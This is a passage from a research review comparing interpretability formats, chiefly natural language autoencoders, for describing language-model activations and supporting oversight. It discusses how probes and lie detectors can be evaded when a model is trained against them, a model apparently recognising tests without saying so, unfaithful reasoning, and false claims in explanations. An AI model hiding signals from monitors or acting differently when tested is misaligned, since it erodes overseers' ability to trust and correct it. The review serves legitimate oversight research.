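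The best results so far come from untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates approximate statistics, such as averages and correlations, for one layer after another, without running the network. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although it often took longer because its code was not optimised. It could sometimes estimate the probability of events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect, with an error below 30%.

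Training introduces structure that these statistics miss, so the method doesn't yet work on trained networks. It also breaks down as networks get deeper. In 2026 ARC launched a contest to improve it. The contest allowed any method, but ARC expected mechanistic methods to win in the end. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the first phase used 32-layer networks, and the second used wider, 16-layer networks and closed to submissions on 17 October. A first-phase entry, skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), scored 4.2 times better than the sampling reference by using a fixed set of well-spaced input points that did not depend on the network. Careful sampling may therefore still be hard to beat in deep networks.

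Paul Christiano, who leads ARC again, says in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the programme rests on two bets. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less likely than not that finding explanations for trained networks is practical. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. The argument that explanations don't need human readers is therefore much more developed than the method meant to replace those readers.

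### Trusting a predictor that nobody can read

Anyone can check a forecast of common behaviour by running the model. This doesn't work for an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which nobody will observe in a test. It also doesn't work for questions about why a model behaves as it does. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to test directly whether Llama refuses requests out of concern for users or fear of liability.

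ARC does not require its algorithm to verify an explanation either. A second algorithm would write the explanation while observing training, and ARC hopes to prove that the resulting estimates are accurate on average over many possible training runs. Such a guarantee would be valuable, but a company releases one particular model, which could be an exception.

Any trained predictor can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test full of admissions but still miss a model that deceives strategically. If developers train a model to keep a probe's score low, the model may learn to hide the signal the probe detects without changing its behaviour.

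Being readable does not necessarily make a predictor safer. Nanda's team predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but for the most part it did not. Readability can still help people foresee a failure. For example, someone who learned that a lie detector relied on admissions would know not to trust it with a careful liar. Christiano hopes that an algorithm will be able to use ARC's explanations to calculate when a model's accuracy will fall, which would provide the same kind of warning without a reader. No one has done this for a trained language model.

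A company that uses a predictor may also have to justify a decision to the person it affects. Suppose it suspends a chemistry teacher's account because a probe for dangerous intent gave a conversation a score of 0.97. The company can defend its policy by showing how often such high scores are right, but that doesn't tell the teacher anything about the conversation or help them argue that they are an exception. If the company could say that a concept labelled "explosives" had been active, the teacher could reply that the lesson was about mining. This helps only if the label is accurate and the concept actually raised the score, because otherwise the teacher would be rebutting a reason that played no part in the decision.

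## How much information is lost in words

The case for unreadable predictors depends on the assumption that putting an activation into words loses useful information. A description may lose information about the activation, information that affects the model's behaviour, or information that a particular reader could have used. The same description can preserve one of these kinds of information well and another poorly.

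### The activation, the behaviour and the reader

Suppose activations vary in only two ways. One component represents the topic of the conversation and accounts for 99% of the variance. The other determines whether the model will refuse a request and accounts for the remaining 1%. A description that conveys the topic perfectly but omits the refusal allows an FVE of 0.99, even though it contains no information about whether the model will refuse. A description that conveys only the refusal would score 0.01, but an auditor who wanted to know why the model refuses requests would still prefer it.

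Researchers can measure how the loss affects behaviour by putting a rebuilt activation into the model and seeing what the model does. There is little such evidence so far. In the rhyming experiment, this kind of replacement worked on Haiku 3.5 but not on Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6's plan may matter most at another layer, may extend over several tokens, or may be at least partly lost in the reconstruction. Only the last possibility would be a loss caused by words.

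How much information is lost depends on the reader. A printout of all 3,584 numbers in an activation from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, would lose nothing, but a person would find it as useless as a model's raw weights.

### Counting the bits

Information theory sets a limit on how well a text of a given length can describe an activation. Suppose that the 3,584 numbers varied independently, each following a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve of the same width. To reach a given FVE, a description would need on average at least this many bits:

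bits = (3,584 / 2) × log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

In other words, cutting the unexplained variance to a quarter costs one bit for every number in the list. For an FVE of 0.70, the formula gives:

1,792 × log₂(1/0.30) ≈ 3,110 bits

Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most log₂(152,000), or about 17.2 bits, and a text of 150 tokens at most about 2,580 bits. NLAs for this model have reached an FVE of 0.70 with descriptions of no more than 150 tokens. If the variance in real activations were spread evenly over all 3,584 directions, 2,580 bits would be too few to reach that FVE, so the variance must be spread unevenly.

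Taken strictly, the calculation proves little more than that, because 2,580 bits are enough for about 2,970 equally important directions. But a token carries 17.2 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely to come next, which would make the text gibberish. If readable prose leaves the equivalent of 16 equally likely choices for each token, it carries 4 bits per token, so a 150-token description carries 600 bits, enough for about 690 directions.

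The job becomes much easier if a few directions dominate. Suppose that 100 directions share 80% of the variance equally. The reconstructor can ignore the other 20% and still leave 10% of the total unexplained within the hundred, which is an eighth of their variance. The cost is:

(100 / 2) × log₂(8) = 150 bits

At 4 bits per token, this takes about 38 tokens. The description doesn't have to specify which hundred directions matter, because the reconstructor learned them during training.

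This shows only that a text has room for the information, not that it states the information in words. A reconstructor that had memorised the activations for a million documents could perfectly rebuild any one document's activations from the words "document 482,113". Choosing one document out of a million takes only 20 bits, and a person reading that description would learn nothing about what the activations contain.

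Šekrst and Geld give a less extreme example, a description of a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" because the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news, the only part that explains anything, would not lower the score.

There is better evidence that NLAs put at least some broad content into words. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted the activations of single words in four open models. For instance, "Greece" plus "Paris" minus "Athens" should give something close to "France". The NLAs had never trained on such combinations, but their descriptions named the expected word 80 to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted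 one. The rate was still 77 to 82% in cases where the word in the place of "Paris" would not have brought up the expected word on its own.

### What a high score can hide

Descriptions from NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B usually have three paragraphs, the last of which covers the final token and what might follow it. Removing that paragraph ruins the rebuilt activation, while removing the other two has hardly any effect. An NLA whose warm start used only final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for one that used all three. But an auditor with the transcript already knows the final token. They are more likely to find what they want to know, such as what the model has assumed about the user, in the first two paragraphs, which barely affect the score.

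Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released NLA for the same model to measure how much fine detail the score reflects. He ran several descriptions through the reconstructor and checked which result was closest to the real activation. The activation's own description gave a closer result than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then had another model change a single claim in the description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", while keeping at least 96% of the wording. The original gave a closer result than these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is compatible with guessing.

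Denamganaï assumes that the original description was true, which is a weakness because NLA descriptions often contain false details, and there is no reason for a false "trademark" to score better than a false "copyright". However, this matters little for the question of loss. A description can identify its activation perfectly even if its details have almost no effect on the reconstruction.

The FVE also depends on what researchers compare the error with. As Blasi Núñez and colleagues explain, NLA training rescales all activations to the same length, so the score ignores length and depends only on direction. If *cos* is the average cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations, and *spread* is the error from always guessing the mean, then:

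FVE = 1 − 2(1 − cos) / spread

If the average similarity is 0.9, the error is 0.2. The FVE is then 0.75 on a varied collection of texts with a spread of 0.8, 0.5 on more uniform texts with a spread of 0.4, and zero on texts with a spread of 0.2, even though the reconstructions are equally close in all three cases. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore measured the spread once, on neutral prompts, and used it for both a model and its fine-tuned versions. Their scores can be compared with one another, but not with scores from papers that used other texts.

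This effect can be large on mathematics problems. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B does well on web text, but when researchers applied it to activations from a set of competition problems, its error was larger than if it had always guessed the set's average activation, so its FVE was below zero. In a narrower test, the researchers took one problem, about how many cans of soup a dollar will buy, and changed only the price of a can. The NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B all did worse than guessing the average activation across the different versions.

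A description can contain information even when its score is negative. Gemma's reconstructions still changed with the price in the right way, although Qwen's did not. Much of Qwen's error on the full set of problems was a constant offset, and correcting for it made more than three-quarters of the reconstructions better than the average.

### Where details go missing

A description can lack a detail because the activation never contained it or because the verbalizer left it out. Only the second is information lost by putting the activation into words. Dingeto (2026) looked for both in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*.

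In one experiment, 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B were changed one at a time to see whether the reconstruction got noticeably worse. It did for only about 2% of the claims, or between 1.6% and 4.2% depending on how large a change counted. The true share is probably higher, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction. The words therefore carry information, though mostly about the general subject.

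Dingeto then trained linear probes to read the same activations directly. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18% of the time. He concludes that most of the missing details were not in the activations. But a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Dingeto also reports that the model's final step, which turns activations into next-token predictions, did pick up specific details from late layers. So some of what the descriptions leave out may still affect what the model writes.

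Invented texts gave a clearer result because Dingeto built them from templates and knew exactly what they contained. In one set of texts about a marketplace, probes could read certain facts from the activations 55 to 72% of the time, but the descriptions stated them correctly only 15 to 26% of the time. Much of the loss here came from the verbalizer. The model was very small and the texts were artificial, so the size of this gap may be different in large models.

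Bazzani and Mossing propose telling the causes apart by how different abilities change during training. They averaged results from 12 training runs across four NLA designs for Qwen3-8B. After the first 100 rounds, the test results followed three patterns.

None of the improved designs raised scores for guessing a blogger's age or for a test on misleading hints. In the second test, Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. A judge had to use a description to tell whether the square had caused Qwen's wrong answer or Qwen would have given that answer anyway. Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may contain little information about the blogger's age or the square's effect, in which case a better verbalizer wouldn't help.

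During training, the NLAs' descriptions got worse at indicating when a book was written and how a model might have solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction improved. The activations must have contained this information, because earlier versions of the same NLAs had reported it. More training of the same kind would worsen this loss of information.

In the third, more encouraging pattern, descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and implanted concepts for most of training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the reward already favours this information and the verbalizer is still learning to report it. FVE could rise in any of the three patterns, so researchers have to test separately for the kind of information they need.

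### Why a description can be more useful than the text

A description can't contain more information about a text's author than the text itself does. The model computes the activation from the text, and the verbalizer writes the description from the activation. Each step can lose information about the author but has no source from which to add any:

information in description ≤ information in activation ≤ information in text

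The verbalizer may have general knowledge, such as how Japanese speakers tend to write English, but it can infer that this author is Japanese only from traces in the activation.

However, the inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, but most people would have to work to find them. Writing it as 89 × 97 adds no information but saves them that work. Similarly, Denamganaï notes that a reader with limited computing power may get more from a description than from the activation it describes.

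Bazzani and Mossing observed such a benefit. They gathered 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 996 book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by writers with nine different native languages. They removed any document that gave the answer away. They then asked Qwen3-8B, in 32 wordings, to guess the author's age group, the period or the native language. Qwen read either the document or only descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in the document. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

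The many wordings matter because a model may contain information that it fails to report when asked in the wrong way. Bazzani and Mossing chose facts that help a model predict text but that chat assistants probably never learn to report. The result suggests that Qwen's activations contained a better estimate of these facts than Qwen could give when given the document and asked about them.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the activations. Qwen received 32 descriptions for each book excerpt (eight for each of four activations) and 64 for each blog post. A specially trained copy of the model had therefore already processed the material dozens of times, and may have added inferences of its own. A stricter comparison would give Qwen the same number of notes written by an ordinary copy that had read the document.

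The benefit also depends on how capable the reader is. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B when given only the text, so someone who just wanted to know a writer's native language would be better off asking Opus and ignoring the activations. The descriptions would still be useful for finding out what Qwen had inferred, since a stronger model can't determine that by reading the text.

### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

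Recovering reasoning that a model doesn't write down would be particularly useful. Math problems are a convenient test, because researchers can tell a model to answer immediately and then look for signs of the intermediate steps in its activations.

In Bazzani and Mossing's version, Qwen3-8B answered 4,913 problems in this way. The NLA described the activation at the colon after "Answer", and a judge checked whether any of five descriptions mentioned a believable method, such as "using Vieta's formula". This standard is lenient because a method can be believable for a problem without being the one Qwen used.

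Researchers applied a stricter standard to the NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, using problems from school competitions. Each model solved 45 of the 123 easiest ones without written working. For these, a language model graded what the description of the last activation before the answer revealed:

| | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 78% |
| Singles out that answer from others mentioned | 42% | 44% |
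| At least hints at relevant reasoning | 76% | 60% |
| Gives a reasonably coherent line of reasoning | 16% | 16% |

One of the best descriptions concerned the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. But descriptions were much less informative when the model was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable. They gave a coherent line of reasoning for only one of Gemma's 78 wrong answers and none of Llama's 78.

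Even the good descriptions may not report reasoning that took place, since the verbalizer may have worked out the steps itself. That would be easier when the answer was correct. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone. A single imitation usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten did as well. The reconstruction score therefore can't show that a description contains more than a capable reader could guess from the problem.

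The low scores don't prove that words are unsuited to the task either. Models of this size may do very little silent reasoning on such problems, or may just guess. As the soup problem showed, these NLAs' errors are also larger than the differences from changing a number in the question. A more accurate NLA might capture steps that the current ones miss.

### Loss measures for each format

Researchers measure what other formats lose in quite different ways:

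| Format | Usual measure | What it counts | What it doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short label | Precision and recall | Whether a unit is active where the label implies | The unit's effects and the rest of the activation |
| NLA description | FVE | How closely the rebuilt activation's direction matches the original | The activation's length, its effects on behaviour, and whether the words state its content |
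| Coined word | Share of a trained behaviour that the word produces | How the model responds to the word | Whether a person understands it |
| Examples | People's accuracy on new inputs | What readers learned about when a unit is active | The unit's effects and inputs unlike those in the test |
| Program for an attention head | Overlap with the head's attention pattern | Which tokens the head reads from | What it copies, and whether its output matters |
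| Causal graph | Share of influence traced to the prompt | How much of one output the readable nodes account for | Whether the labels are right, and what happens on other prompts |
| Predictor | Accuracy of its forecasts | How often it is right on test inputs | The reasons for the behaviour, and unfamiliar inputs |
| Heuristic explanation | Total surprise, in bits | The explanation's length plus what it leaves unexplained | Whether a person can read it |

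The scores for programs, NLAs and causal graphs can't be used to rank how much information each loses, because they are shares of different things. Programs for Llama-3B's attention heads had an average overlap of 79%, which is a share of attention weight. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reached an FVE of 0.70, which is a share of variance. One of Anthropic's causal graphs traced 61% of the influence on a single answer back to the prompt.

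The scores also have different zero points. An FVE of zero means doing no better than the average activation, but a program that always chooses the first token can have an overlap of 0.99 with some heads. Total surprise isn't a fraction, and lower values are better. Researchers also can't convert the other scores into bits, because the bit calculation for NLAs depends on how the variance is distributed, and bits don't measure how much a reader understands.

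A fairer comparison would give the same reader each kind of explanation and ask the same questions about the model's behaviour. But which explanation did better would depend on the questions. The label "prices" would help the reader predict whether the price unit fires on "the ticket was £45", and the causal graph would help the reader predict what the model writes after an engineer turns the unit off.

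## Whether a readable description is a true one

A false description can make readers confident of something untrue, rather than just leaving them uninformed as an omission would. Anthropic counts an NLA explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, which leaves open whether readers should believe the explanation.

Šekrst and Geld worry that readers will assume a readable description is a true one. They note that Anthropic introduced NLAs as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and that news coverage repeated the idea. A regulator who accepts this idea might treat an explanation as testimony, or treat the lack of a worrying one as proof that nothing is wrong. They draw a parallel with a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice, and gave reasons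 for choosing a face they had rejected. These reasons read much like genuine ones, and the researchers knew the reasons were wrong only because they had a separate record of each choice.

A claim in an NLA explanation can be about the input or the model. Readers can check the transcript to see whether the input mentions a certain king, but there is no way to directly observe whether the model suspects it is being tested. Almost all accuracy measurements so far cover only claims about the input.

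### How often claims about the input are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each checkable claim with the source. The source supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named an entity such as a person, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

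This is why the researchers advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur. They compared explanations for the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. But a systematic mistake could also recur, because neighbouring activations have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all.

Results for open models are worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for such models. A judge model found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93% of the claims in their explanations. For example, one source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

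The same explanations were still informative enough for a judge that saw nothing else to pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. This is possible because a reader can tell even from the invented names that the passage is about someone's real name. The explanations also captured finer distinctions, such as whether Alice lent Bob a book or Bob lent one to Alice, and did so better as training progressed.

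However, training did not make the claims more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Claude's NLAs. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved.

These rates don't directly measure how often NLAs are wrong about the model. When Opus 4.6 took an English-speaking user for a Russian, the prompt didn't state the user's nationality. A judge comparing the explanation with the prompt would probably have marked "the user is Russian" as unsupported, even though that claim led researchers to the faulty training data. But it seems much less likely that a model represented one performer as having three other names.

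### An NLA that started from false statements

A verbalizer first learns to write descriptions by training on Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. To test how much the finished NLA depends on these guesses, researchers altered them and used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers ended every guess with the Roman senator Cato's line "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". After the warm start, the verbalizer added this sentence to every description. Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 rounds, about an eighth of the total. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up part of the 150-token limit without helping the reconstructor.

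The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for example by comparing a list of retailers to the city's merchant networks. Only 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 rounds, and 0.6% after 200. Training therefore seems good at removing a bias unrelated to the activation.

It was much worse at removing falsehoods that varied with the text. In the last experiment, the researchers told Claude to make only false statements related to each text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one NLA on these statements and another on normal guesses, and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the claims in both NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

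| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the normal NLA, but 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. The researchers call a claim that fits the text "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows what the activation contains. Training also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible.

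The researchers suggest two explanations, and both could be right. First, a few true words may be enough for a good reconstruction. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, and the paragraph about the final token contributes most to the score. Second, the false claims may follow a pattern. If a verbalizer always described baking recipes as texts about dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" means a baking recipe.

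Two NLAs with almost the same FVE differed more than tenfold in plausibility, so a high FVE is poor evidence that an NLA's claims are true. But the experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration, and claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA are far more accurate, although its FVE is only 0.61. The results therefore don't show that most claims about frontier models are false.

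### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Denamganaï explains the gap by treating training and oversight as different games. In training, the reconstructor rebuilds one activation from one description, whereas an overseer has to choose between rival descriptions, such as one saying that a user asked about trademarks and another saying that the user asked about copyright.

His test with altered claims, described earlier, fits this account. Descriptions always identified their own activation, but they beat altered versions containing one false claim only 60.2% of the time across 35 conversations. That result is compatible with guessing. There may still be a weak signal, because the rate was only 48 to 51% for edits that swapped a word without deliberately making a claim false.

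A false claim adds little to the reconstruction error because of the direction in which it moves the reconstruction. The reconstruction already points about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, but almost entirely sideways, so its angle to the real activation hardly changes. On average, a rival description with one false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, far less than the 1.78 degrees added by a light paraphrase that kept every claim.

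The test favored the NLA in one respect, because it relied on the reconstructor, whose result could be compared with the real activation. A human overseer can't make that comparison. But the test covered only claims that could be checked against the conversation, and results might be better or worse for claims about plans or intentions. Denamganaï also did not test how well someone could do by reading the conversation alone. He suggests adding rival descriptions to the training objective. This would be easiest for claims about the input, because the training data must specify which description is true.

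Šekrst and Geld argue more broadly that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an internal state, not for explaining what that state does. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick them out and still be wrong about what the suspect did that night. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how a model got from Dallas to Austin. The two descriptions would score equally if the reconstructor needed only the idea of Texas, but swapping the Texas feature for a California one tests what the feature does.

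Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from explanations damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The effect was noisy, but it seems to count against this argument. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. If the score depends on how close the wording is to the content of the activation, true claims will do best on average because they are usually the closest. This reading is more convincing, and it fits Denamganaï's angles. The deleted claims were also all about the text, so the result provides no evidence about claims that explain a state's role.

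### Whose knowledge a description contains

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, define privileged information as what someone can learn from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They tested two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model, often a copy of the one under study, and lets that model complete a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the activations from a whole text.

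Earlier researchers had evaluated these methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B the original text and the question, but no activations. It averaged 64% correct, the same as LIT, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. When they used Ministral 8B instead, the model without activations did better than both methods. A good score on these questions therefore can't show that a method has found anything beyond the input.

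Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people to separate the describer's knowledge from the model's. When the biographies matched what one might guess from a person's name, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. When they also invented the countries, foods and games, both methods scored zero on every question, although the model under study had learned the facts. The zero could mean that the activations they examined didn't contain the facts, but the drop after shuffling suggests that LIT had mostly been guessing from names.

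In the more telling reverse experiment, Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the describer but not to the model under study. A faithful describer should have scored zero, because the activations couldn't contain facts the model had never learned. LIT scored 12 to 45%, depending on the question. Some answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of options, but it could have learned those options only from its own training.

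An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so the two usually store the same facts. The verbalizer can get from "Dallas" to "Texas" as easily as the model can, which makes it harder to detect when a description contains the verbalizer's inference instead of the model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests of informativeness. They use the tests to compare NLAs with one another, not to show that NLAs reveal something the input doesn't.

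### Attempts to reward true claims

Some researchers have tried to make the verbalizer more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing developed extensions to NLAs that reduce the number of false claims.

Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward rose, but individual claims showed no improvement in a separate audit. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences in ways that changed which ones the reward counted.

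Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task itself. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" is informative, but those two directions average to zero, so the reconstructor can't make a better guess than before. In general, if *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the smallest expected error is:

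smallest error = 2 − 2‖μ‖

In this example, the error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement. Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the description "east or west" rules out north, so the verbalizer gets a reward.

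On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. However, the reward still depends on predicting activations, and the researchers acknowledge that it may continue to favour unsupported wording.

### Training the model instead of the describer

Dingeto argues for changing the model under study rather than the verbalizer. He bases part of his case on toy experiments with invented texts. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer developed false wording that the reconstructor relied on. When he replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of this wording that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The false wording was therefore a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor it was trained with. Switching reconstructors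 could also catch codes that the paraphrasing tests on Claude's NLAs would miss.

His alternative, called RECAP, adds simple linear predictors while the model itself is training. They try to read chosen facts from its activations, and the model pays a penalty when they fail:

loss = language-modelling loss + w · prediction error for the chosen facts

*w* sets the weight of the penalty. In the toy setting, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, 44 to 46% of the words they said were in the text did appear there, compared with 6% without RECAP.

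RECAP did more to help a separate probe check the verbalizer. Given one true and one false claim about the chosen content, the probe ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto then simulated an adversary who put lies into the descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The adversary avoided about 87% of the penalty a lie would normally bring. Even so, the probe ranked true claims above the lies 95% of the time with RECAP, but did no better than chance without it.

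RECAP protects only facts that the developer chose in advance. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model can't choose them, and adding RECAP to a finished model requires more training. A model may also store a fact without using it. In Dingeto's tests, changing the activations that held the chosen content barely affected behaviour.

### Independent checks and hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLA explanations as a source of hypotheses and don't rely on the reconstruction score either. They backed each case study with another method, such as searching the training data or drawing an attribution graph.

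The hardest case was the claim that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. Researchers compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction linked to being tested. References to testing in the NLA explanations generally rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way, so the experiments don't establish that the model believed it was in a test.

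They also argue that the advice to use NLAs only for hypotheses is soundest when researchers can check those hypotheses against other evidence, which is when the advice is least needed. Researchers could confirm the hypothesis about Russian speakers because the faulty training examples existed. Researchers investigating strategic deception or a hidden goal in a production model may have no comparable record to check.

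Šekrst and Geld propose that reports separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that explains what the state does. Researchers would then test a sample of the explanatory claims by editing them and rebuilding the activation from the edited description. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the claim remains unverified. If it does, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether behaviour changes as the claim implies. This would take less work than drawing a causal graph for every prompt, but as in the reward experiment, the added difference may act like an extra instruction in the prompt.

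Another proposal is to publish the rate of false claims about the input and treat it as the minimum rate of false claims about the model. Publishing the rate is sensible, but calling it a minimum goes beyond the evidence. Being harder to check doesn't make claims about a model's processing more likely to be false, and nobody has measured how often they are false.

### Formats whose errors are easier to see

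Any format that includes prose has this problem to some extent. Activation oracles are probably more prone to it than NLAs, because the auditor's question suggests what a plausible answer would look like. The reasoning a model writes before its answer has a similar weakness. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which models followed a biased hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. The labels on a causal graph and the notes on a program can also be wrong even when the arrows and the code are right.

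A short label is a narrower claim, so researchers can count its errors, as they did when a neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to fire on Thursday. Examples of a unit's activity can't be false in the same way, because each records what the unit did, but a misleading selection of examples looks the same as a fair one.

Errors in programs, causal graphs and predictors can be easier to detect than errors in verbal descriptions. A program gives the wrong output, an intervention doesn't have the effect that an arrow in the graph implies, or a forecast is wrong. But someone has to run the test on the right inputs. A program that misses an attention head's one important exception will still pass tests on ordinary stories, and an untested graph looks as authoritative as a tested one.

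Formats such as programs have an advantage over sentences because they already specify what should happen. To test a sentence such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news", researchers must first turn it into a prediction, for example that suppressing the state will make the model deliver the news more bluntly. Once they have done so, a test can refute the sentence as clearly as it can refute a program.

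## Which formats improve oversight decisions

The practical measure of an explanation is uplift, meaning how much better someone does a task with the explanation than without it. Accuracy alone doesn't determine usefulness, because a true explanation may not help with any decision and a partly false one can still lead an investigator to the right place. In most recent studies, AI agents used the explanations, so the results apply directly to language models and only suggest how well people would do.

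### Tracing an odd behaviour to its cause

The clearest published success for explanations in words is their use in investigating why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt. The prompt, presented by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mentioned vodka, but the NLA explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers then counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each case, the explanations mentioned that language well before the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model had inferred the user's language from very weak cues, which led the researchers to suspect, and later find, the half-translated training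 examples.

The explanations may have been less necessary than this account implies. For *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at it. Opus 4.1 ranked the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 ranked it first in three and in its top three in six. Both models did at least as well on the 491 case and on one in which Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 although its own working gave 24. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles and three of them on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to play down these tools.

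The descriptions were written by people who knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. A list of five guesses also doesn't show which one is right. The NLA explanations gave the researchers a reason to look for one particular fault in a huge body of training data. But in that case they were useful for choosing between hypotheses, not for producing one nobody would have thought of.

### Finding a hidden motive

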